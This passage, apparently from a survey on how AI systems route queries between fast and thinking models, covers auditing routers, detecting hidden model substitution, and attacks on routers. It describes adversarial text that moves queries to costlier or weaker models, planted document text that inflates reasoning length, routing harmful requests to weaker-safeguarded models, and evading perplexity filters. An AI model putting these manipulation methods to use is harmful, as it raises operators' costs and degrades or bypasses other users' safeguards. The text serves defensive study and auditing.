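The vector r is the direction being tested, and λ sets how strongly it is applied. Sheng and colleagues derived r from the average difference between activations for harder and easier mathematics problems. Adding r made models reason for longer, while subtracting it shortened their reasoning and usually lowered their accuracy. The length of the final answer, after the reasoning, did not change. This is good evidence that something related to difficulty influences how long these models reason, because simply damaging a model is unlikely to have opposite effects in the two directions and leave the answer's length unchanged.

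Simpler interventions change the text. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025; not the Lin and colleagues who studied training on stored answers) noticed that when a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved MATH500 problems, its shortest reasoning tended to begin with "To" or "First" and its longest with "Okay" or "Alright". The model might simply have used "To" on easier problems, so they forced it to begin with "To" on every problem in four tests. Its output shrank by a factor of 5.4 on average, and that of a 32-billion-parameter model by a factor of 3.3. The smaller model kept 60% of its original accuracy and the larger one kept 68%. Because the problems were the same, the first word must have caused the difference.

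*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) likewise treats the first few tokens as the point where a model commits to straightforward or backtracking reasoning. On arithmetic problems with altered rules, models usually took the straightforward approach by default, and starting with a word such as "Okay" improved performance by up to 60%. An auditor could look for bad choices by forcing the opening that the model didn't choose and comparing the results. But forcing a word shows only that the word can set the mode. In normal use, earlier activations influence which word the model writes, so the model may have largely made the choice before writing it.

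Some steering experiments find no effect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish three types of reasoning: deduction, induction and choosing the best explanation. The probes were 100% accurate, but each type came from a different set of questions, so a probe could succeed by recognising the set. When they steered the model from one type towards another, accuracy recovered in 40.0% of cases, compared with 31.7% for random directions. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one (p = 0.286).

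They also removed information about the source of each question, and the probes' accuracy fell to chance. This result is weaker than it looks because the source and the type of reasoning were the same label, so removing one necessarily removed the other, whatever the model had encoded. A better test would need different types of reasoning within the same set of questions. Thinking was switched off throughout the experiment, so it raises a concern about probes in general but does not test how a model chooses whether to think.

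Probes can also miss signals that matter. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations that represent the objects changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from these activations, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. An auditor who relied on probes would have misjudged both the middle and final layers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly found that many of the features that probes rely on most in language models have little effect on behaviour.

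Reasoning models encode a signal of their own chances of success, but it is uncertain whether they use it. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that people find hard, including problems it could reliably solve. They conclude that the length of its reasoning follows how hard people find a problem, not the model's own risk of failure. But its output was also longer where its success rate was lower, as one would expect if it did use the signal. Comparing problems that people find equally hard but that the model solves at different rates would help separate the two explanations, and steering the signal would test directly whether the model uses it.

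Engineers can make a system use an otherwise unused signal by connecting a probe to a switch, as in Self-Route. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues built a router this way to choose among five options: two small models and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of effort. On the MATH test, it matched the 92% accuracy of the highest effort level at about 70% lower cost. An auditor can examine such a router more easily than a choice spread through a model's weights, because the router's estimate and threshold are explicit.

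### Testing a router from outside

Most people who want to audit a commercial system have no access to its activations. They can still send it queries.

One useful test sends pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words, for example "What are the effects of suddenly stopping sertraline?" and "what happens if i just stop taking sertraline". Suppose an auditor sends 200 such pairs and can see which model answers:

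| | Casual version sent to thinking | Casual version sent to fast |
|---|---|---|
| Formal version sent to thinking | 90 | 38 |
| Formal version sent to fast | 12 | 60 |

The route changed in 50 pairs. If wording made no difference, the changes should go in each direction about equally often, and a split at least as uneven as 38 to 12 would happen less than once in a thousand tests. The router therefore probably sends formal writing to the thinking model more often than casual writing. To find out whether this does harm, the auditor still has to run the casual versions through the thinking model and compare the answers.

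Changing a request's wording without changing its meaning is hard. For example, "just stop" may suggest that the writer is about to stop, which could be a good reason to choose a different model. Auditors can ask people who don't know the purpose of the test whether both versions request the same information, and discard the pairs that differ.

Repeating an identical query shows how consistent the router is, but a few repeats give only a rough estimate. If 7 of 10 repeats go to the thinking model, the true rate could plausibly be from 35% to 93%. With 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. Each repeat should start a new conversation, since earlier messages can affect the choice. The repeats should also be close together in time, because a router that keeps learning, as the GPT-5 router did, may change during testing.

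If the system doesn't disclose the route, the auditor has to infer it from the delay or the style of the answer. This inference can be wrong, because a slow response may come from a thinking model or a busy server. Classifying people's strategies from their choices in the two-step task can go wrong in much the same way.

Even a correct mode label may not show how much a model reasoned, because the model can still reason in its answer when thinking is switched off. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B averaged 4,062 tokens on the AIME 2024 problems with thinking off and solved 24%, compared with 11,394 tokens and 63% with thinking on. An auditor should therefore check both which mode the system selected and how much the model wrote.

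### Which model served the request?

A provider may also answer with a cheaper model than the one the customer asked for, without telling them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways to detect this hidden routing.

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Models could usually name their family or developer, but they gave reliable answers to fewer than 5% of questions about details such as their size. The test also often failed when the model had a hidden instruction to claim another identity.

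Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise a model's style. Earlier work found that such classifiers could identify different models with about 98% accuracy, and could tell larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80% accuracy. Cai and colleagues tried them on quantized models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory and computing time. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

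A statistical test can compare many answers at once. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then calculates:

difference = (average similarity within the trusted answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

Cai and colleagues measured similarity by counting the positions where two answers have the same token. If answers match at 10 positions on average both within and between the sets, the difference is 0. If answers from different sets match at only 7 on average, the difference is 10 + 10 − 2 × 7 = 6. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the two sets many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

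This test worked on large models when the provider replaced every answer with one from a quantized version. When the provider replaced only 20% of them, the test flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest provider. Honest providers can also fail the test, because their software and settings differ.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses both problems. It uses a copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer is:

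score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

An answer has a high surprise score when it contains tokens to which the advertised model gives a low probability. Different settings at an honest provider tend to shift all the scores together, while occasional answers from another model stand out individually. API-TAIL first adjusts for the overall shift, then counts the answers with scores above 3. It raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider would be likely to produce.

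With 200 requests, API-TAIL wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time across 26 services. When a cheaper model wrote 10% of the answers, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It failed in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served by its own developer. Even when that version wrote a quarter of the answers, API-TAIL detected the substitution only 7% of the time.

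API-TAIL needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as those in ChatGPT. It can show that some answers in a batch probably came from another model, but it can't reliably identify which ones. If a service uses the advertised model but gives it less time to reason, a test of the model's identity won't detect that.

Token probabilities provide stronger evidence than text, but auditors can use them only if providers share them. In March 2025, OpenAI's interface gave the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic's gave none. The probabilities also varied slightly with the hardware and software, so auditors can't require an exact match.

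Secure hardware could provide better proof. Some processors can run a model in a protected area and certify which program and weights they used. In a test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced the number of tokens processed per second by only about 3%. The provider has to agree to use this hardware, and the customer has to trust its manufacturer. A certificate could prove that a particular router made the choice, but not that the choice was good.

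A provider could also recognise common test questions and use the advertised model only for those. Auditors can make their tests harder to recognise by mixing them with ordinary queries and avoiding public benchmarks.

### What an audit record should contain

Providers don't need to infer their own router's choices, because they can record them. A useful record would have at least seven fields:

| Field | Example | What an auditor can check |
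|---|---|---|
| Options available | Fast and thinking | Whether a usage limit or a fault had removed an option |
| Signal | Predicted gain from thinking: 6 points | Whether the router's estimates are accurate |
| Threshold | 8 points | Whether the router followed its rule, and whether the rule changed |
| Route | Fast, 310 tokens | Which model answered, and how much it wrote |
| Override | None | Whether a user, a safety rule or a usage limit changed the route |
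| Cost | 0.1 cents, 1.2 seconds | What the provider paid and how long the user waited |
| Outcome | Fast wrong, thinking right | Whether the other route would have been better |

In this example, the router followed its rule, since 6 is below 8. If queries with a predicted gain of 6 points actually gain 20, the signal underestimates the gain. If the prediction is accurate but users would consider a gain of 6 points worth the extra processing, the threshold is too high. If the record showed a signal of 12, the same route and no override, the software probably failed to apply the rule. Without the signal and the threshold, an auditor would see only a wrong answer and couldn't tell which of these three faults caused it. The record should also include the versions of the router and the models, so that an auditor can repeat the test.

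Outcomes on the other route are the most expensive part to collect, but a provider can collect them for a random sample of queries, as with early exit. If a thinking answer costs ten times as much as a fast one, running a random 2% of queries in the worked example through the rejected route would add about 5% to the cost. In 1,000 queries, this sample would contain only about one of the 50 missed hard queries. In 100,000, it would contain about 100 missed hard queries, enough to compare subjects with many queries but perhaps not those with few.

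Much less information is public about commercial routers. OpenAI disclosed the GPT-5 router's options and the kinds of input it used, but not its threshold or error rate. While ChatGPT offered Auto, Fast and Thinking, a user could have run a small version of the audit by hand by sending the same questions through all three. Microsoft's Foundry router comes closer to a full record, since developers set the options and can see which one the router chose each time.

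Providers can reasonably object that detailed records threaten privacy. A conversation may contain medical or financial information, and the route itself can be sensitive. If a service sends messages that show signs of distress to a particular model, its routing records also identify the people it judged to be in distress. The provider can reduce this risk by running the second route immediately, keeping the result and the conversation's subject, and deleting the text. But nobody can then check whether the provider graded the answer correctly, so an audit would also need a smaller set of conversations from people who agreed to share them.

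Checking whether a router treats groups of users fairly is also difficult because the auditor has to know who belongs to each group. Paired prompts avoid this problem by wording the same request in different ways, so the auditor needs no data about real users. They can show, for example, that a router responds to dialect, but not how many people this affects.

The security objection is that anyone who knows the exact signal and threshold can work out how to word a query to get the route they want. This is a good reason not to publish them in full, but a weak reason to withhold them from an independent auditor who has agreed to keep them confidential. It is an even weaker reason to withhold error rates by subject, which would help users decide when to select the thinking model themselves and would reveal little about how to manipulate the router.

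## How can the choice be manipulated, and what protects it?

A router reads text that its operator doesn't control, including the user's message and sometimes a web page, email or document that the system has added to the prompt. If the router has learned that certain words or formats usually accompany hard questions, text with those features can change the route without changing the task. For example, adding irrelevant text to a question about the sum of 17 and 25 doesn't change the answer, but it may make the router send the question to the thinking model. The router can therefore make the system fail even when both answering models work perfectly.

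### Control-plane integrity

In a computer network, the control plane determines where traffic goes. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, use the term for any system that directs queries among language models. They define control-plane integrity, informally, as the property that nobody can subvert the system's decisions with adversarial queries. An operator's policy might be:

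queries sent to the strong model ÷ all queries ≤ ε

If ε is 0.5 and an attacker causes 90 of 100 queries to go to the strong model, integrity has failed even if all 100 answers are correct. This differs from most attacks on language models, which try to change what the model writes.

An attacker may want to run up the operator's costs or get better answers than they paid for. If an app charges 2 cents per query and the strong model costs 5 cents, the operator loses 3 cents on each query from a user who always gets the strong model.

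Shafran and colleagues tested the four open-source routers from RouteLLM, with thresholds meant to send about half of all queries to the strong model. Attackers who knew how a router worked added the same text to every query, which moved between 73% and 100% of the weak model's queries to the strong model, depending on the router and the type of question. No queries moved from the strong model to the weak one. The answers did not get worse, and with GPT-4 as the strong model, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 62% to 86% for one router. Attackers who knew only a different router, and tailored the added text to each query, moved between 11% and 100% of the weak model's queries to the strong model.

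They also tested three commercial routers in late 2024, using additions prepared on the open-source ones:

| Router | Sent to the stronger model before | Effect of the additions |
|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | Moved 79–91% of the other queries and raised costs about 1.7 times |
| NotDiamond | 82% | Moved 15–21% of the other queries |
| OpenRouter | 4% | 9 of 40 additions moved every query and raised costs over 8 times, while the rest had no effect |

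NotDiamond was more resistant, partly because it already favoured the strong model. But even with another pair of models, where it sent only 54% of queries to the stronger one, the additions switched only 13–16% of the rest to the stronger one.

A sudden rise in costs does not prove an attack. When Shafran and colleagues set thresholds using ordinary chat questions, the routers sent about 98% of exam and mathematics questions to the strong model, with no attacker involved.

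### Which harm is easiest to cause?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, tested the same four routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. They distinguish three harms. An attacker can raise costs by sending easy queries to the strong model, lower quality by sending hard queries to the weak one, or make compliance with a harmful request more likely by sending it to a model with weaker safeguards.

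On school mathematics, attackers moved these percentages of the queries that would otherwise have taken the other route:

| Router | To strong, scores visible | To strong, scores hidden | To weak, scores visible | To weak, scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small text classifier | 98.6 | 90.4 | 74.2 | 38.8 |
| Matrix factorization | 99.2 | 62.8 | 94.8 | 77.4 |
| Similarity to past queries | 89.6 | 79.4 | 71.4 | 17.8 |
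| Language model | 85.8 | 41.0 | 10.4 | 29.8 |

Raising costs was generally the easiest harm to cause, partly because irrelevant text tends to make a query look more complex, which hinders attackers trying to send it to the weak model. Some of their attempts made the language-model router favour the strong model slightly more. The matrix factorization router was an exception when scores were hidden, as attackers moved more queries to the weak model than to the strong one.

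The results with hidden scores may exaggerate the danger. Attackers in that condition were supposed to know nothing about the router, but Zhang and colleagues used the same four routers to help prepare the attacks and to test them. Real attackers would usually have to prepare on routers other than the one they target.

The two harms also differ in who notices them. Manipulating the matrix factorization router towards the weak model cut accuracy from 38% to 15%, close to the weak model's own 14%. Manipulating it towards the strong model raised accuracy to about 58%, so users would have no reason to complain and the operator might learn of the problem only from the bill.

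For both of these harms, Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who intercepts and alters other people's queries. Someone with that access could also read private messages or change the answers, so misrouting would be a minor worry. An attacker could more realistically reach other people's queries by planting text in a document that the system retrieves, but neither study tested this.

To find out why the attacks work, Zhang and colleagues compared activations in the language-model router's last layer for 1,129 easy queries and 1,156 hard ones, with and without manipulation. When they reduced the activations to a form they could plot, the manipulated queries formed a compact cluster, far from ordinary easy queries and closer to ordinary hard ones. The researchers conclude that the added text makes easy queries resemble hard ones, which moves them across the router's decision boundary.

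This explanation is plausible, but the analysis covers only one of the four routers, and a plot discards most of the information in the activations. The cluster was also compact, which suggests that manipulated queries differ from genuinely hard ones in ways a detector could use.

### Attacks that need only the router's choices

Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Rome Attack*, gave the attacker less information. Their attacker sees which model a router selects but not its scores or design, and can send it only 120 queries. Against OpenRouter, those queries cost 98 cents. The study, from the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, covers seven open-source routers and two commercial ones, OpenRouter and GPT-5-Auto. Averaged over six sets of questions, the share of queries sent to expensive models changed as follows:

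| Router | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, similarity | 24% | 77% |
| RouteLLM, text classifier | 40% | 89% |
| RouteLLM, matrix factorization | 56% | 95% |
| RouteLLM, language model | 62% | 81% |
| GraphRouter | 64% | 87% |
| P2L | 67% | 74% |
| RouterDC | 72% | 94% |
| OpenRouter | 27% | 74% |

Tang and colleagues call the last column the attack success rate, but it includes queries that would have gone to an expensive model anyway. For RouterDC, the attack raised the share of queries sent to an expensive model by 22 percentage points, to 94%. For P2L, it raised the share by only seven points, and an ordinary request for step-by-step reasoning produced the same increase.

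The result for OpenRouter is less certain than the table suggests. Before manipulation, it sent an average of 37% of school mathematics questions to expensive models, but the standard deviation over three runs was 53 percentage points, so its routing must have varied widely between runs. However, prices also suggest that manipulation sent more questions to expensive models, since the average price per token rose about 2.7 times on one set of questions and 2.9 times on another.

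The evidence for GPT-5-Auto is indirect, because ChatGPT did not show which model had answered. Tang and colleagues took an addition prepared for OpenRouter and tried it on 50 questions. A language model acting as judge rated the answer to the manipulated version as better 64% of the time. If the manipulation had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6.5% of the time.

They also trained a classifier to recognise the style of GPT-5's thinking mode. Its average score rose from 0.41 to 0.69, compared with 0.87 for answers known to come from the thinking mode and 0.23 for those known to come from the fast one. The added text might have changed the fast model's style without changing the route, although in one published example ChatGPT went from no visible thinking to 51 seconds of it. The manipulation probably influenced the GPT-5 router, but the experiment can't show how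 often.

Many commercial routers name the selected model so that customers can check their bills, and Tang and colleagues used this information to prepare their attacks. Hiding the model's name would make such attacks harder to prepare, but customers could no longer audit the router, and attackers could still try additions that had worked elsewhere.

### Slower exits and longer reasoning

An attacker can also make a single model do more computation. An early-exit network stops when an intermediate answer looks certain enough, so an input that keeps the network's confidence low forces it to run more layers. In *A Panda? No, It's a Sloth*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2021) altered images to have this effect and removed 90–100% of the benefit of early exits. In a typical deployment on small connected devices, responses took 1.5 to 5 times as long. Training the networks on altered images gave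 only limited protection.

*OverThink* (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks on reasoning models in which the attacker controls a document that the model reads while answering someone else's question. The planted text slowed models by up to 46 times on questions about a passage, but the answers still fitted the question. A user would see only a long wait, and the operator would pay for the extra tokens.

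### Filtering unusual inputs

One defence is to reject text that looks unnatural. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and a small model can calculate it with little compute. For one router, Shafran and colleagues found a perplexity threshold that caught 97% of manipulated mathematics questions and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones. When they redesigned the attack to produce more natural text, the same threshold caught none. Evading the filter did weaken the attack, reducing the share of queries it moved on that router from 98% to 70%.

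A large language model could check whether each query looks natural, or rewrite it to remove anything odd. But the extra model call for every query could use up the savings from routing, and rewriting can make the answer worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a majority vote of all four routers, but attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time, because text that works against one router often works against the others.

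Zhang and colleagues' detector, RerouteGuard, compares each new query with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons suggest manipulation. This takes 0.009 seconds, whereas the routers take 0.04 to 8 seconds. They report over 99% accuracy, and in their main tests the detector reduced successful attacks to zero.

The additions in these tests were new, but they came from the same three attack methods as those in the training data, so the tests don't show how well the detector would recognise a new method. The tests of how well it prevents misrouting covered only attempts to send easy queries to the strong model, so the detector's effect on the other two harms is unknown.

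False alarms are a larger problem than the headline figure suggests. Half of the queries in the main tests were manipulated, whereas in ordinary use nearly all queries are honest. The study gives an average false-alarm rate below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. Suppose 100 of 100,000 queries are manipulated and the detector catches them all:

| False-alarm rate | Manipulated queries blocked | Honest queries blocked | Share of blocked queries that were manipulated |
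|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 100 | about 2,500 | 3.8% |
| 4% | 100 | about 4,000 | 2.4% |

In either case, over 95% of the blocked queries would come from honest users. Some of these users would be the people who most need the strong model, since the detector was 96% accurate on 11,421 genuinely complex questions and so blocked roughly 450 of them. An operator could send suspicious queries to the weak model instead of blocking them, but an attacker could then lower the quality of answers just by triggering the detector.

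A detector can also be nearly perfect on familiar queries and fail on others. Zhang and colleagues trained a simpler version of their detector that judged each query by itself. It did very well on open-ended questions but flagged more than 85% of honest exam and mathematics questions. Comparing queries in pairs fixed this on their tests, but the exam and mathematics tests each had only 100 honest questions. Even with no false alarms in 100 questions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%.

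Attackers who could see only the RerouteGuard detector's scores and adapted to them never succeeded. Those with full access to it succeeded 26–32% of the time, compared with 86–99% without the detector. Zhang and colleagues tried only one adaptation of each attack, so a persistent attacker might do better. These results are useful evidence that filtering can make known attacks much harder, but an operator should not rely on RerouteGuard to stop nearly all attacks.

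### Limits and monitoring

A spending limit works even if the system can't recognise manipulated text, but it can leave other users with worse answers. Suppose an app pays for at most 500 strong-model answers a day. An attacker can't push the bill above that amount. But if the attacker uses 400 of the answers, everyone else has to share the remaining 100, and once those run out, their hard questions go to the weak model. A limit of 20 answers per user would stop an attacker with one account from doing this, but an attacker with 20 accounts could still use 400.

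Shafran and colleagues suggest monitoring the share of each user's queries that goes to the strong model. An unusually high share may indicate manipulation, and the router could then raise that user's threshold. However, a researcher who asks hard questions may also have a high share. A threshold that kept every user's share equal would send some of the researcher's hard questions to the weak model while using the strong one for other people's easy questions.

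Monitoring also needs enough data about each user. Suppose honest users' queries go to the strong model half the time. If the monitor flags anyone whose first ten queries all go there, it will wrongly flag about 98 of every 100,000 honest users. Waiting for 20 queries reduces the expected number to about 0.1, but an attacker can avoid the check by opening new accounts and sending only a few queries from each. Identity checks or deposits make extra accounts harder to open, but they also inconvenience honest users.

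An operator can reduce the third harm without detecting manipulation by applying equal safeguards on every route. As Zhang and colleagues note, a system is only as secure as its weakest model, so a strict thinking model gives little protection if the fast model complies with requests that the thinking model refuses. The operator can train every model to the same standard or check all inputs and outputs with a separate filter. Both options take computation and testing, and each new model needs testing before it joins the system. Equal safeguards also matter when a service routes sensitive conversations to a specially prepared model, because the default model must still reply safely to any sensitive message the router misses.

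### Requests for a quick or careful answer

A user who asks for a quick or careful answer is also trying to influence the route, but this is a legitimate instruction. Users often have better information than the router about what is at stake and how long they can wait.

Some routers are poor at recognising such requests. Shafran and colleagues found that directly telling the RouteLLM routers to treat a query as complex had little effect, although adding irrelevant text changed where most queries were sent. In tests by Tang and colleagues, a request for step-by-step reasoning raised the share of queries sent to expensive models from 27% to 42% on OpenRouter, but lowered it from 56% to 54% on RouteLLM's matrix factorization router.

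A better design would separate the user's preference from the estimate of difficulty. The rule for predictive routers has separate terms for the value of a correct answer and the expected gain from thinking. Suppose the router estimates that thinking raises the chance of a correct answer by 6 percentage points and costs 4 cents more. If a correct answer is worth 50 cents, the gain is worth 3 cents and the router should choose the fast model. If the user selects a "careful" setting that raises the value to $1, the gain is worth 6 cents and the router should choose thinking. The estimate of 6 points stays the same, so an auditor could see from the record that the user's preference changed the route.

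Setting the preference for fast or deliberate processing with a button or menu is safer than typing it in the prompt, because text in a retrieved document can't change the setting. But many people never change a default, and others will type their request anyway. The router could accept typed requests only from the user's own message, although this fails when the user pastes in someone else's text. Separating the preference from the difficulty estimate also leaves the estimate open to manipulation, since the router still has to read the question.

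Whether a request is manipulation depends on who makes it and what they are entitled to, as well as on its wording. A student who asks for careful reasoning is using the service as intended if their plan includes it. The same request in an email that the student's assistant is summarising should have no effect, because the sender has no right to spend the student's money or time. A user who adds meaningless text to get a model their plan doesn't include is closer to an attacker, even though nobody else's answers get worse.

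Operators can avoid judging most of these cases by giving each user an allowance for the strong model or charging users according to which model answers. Users who ask for more thinking then use their own allowance or money. However, if someone else's text triggers the thinking, it uses up the user's allowance instead of the operator's money, so the user needs to be able to see what used the allowance and dispute it.
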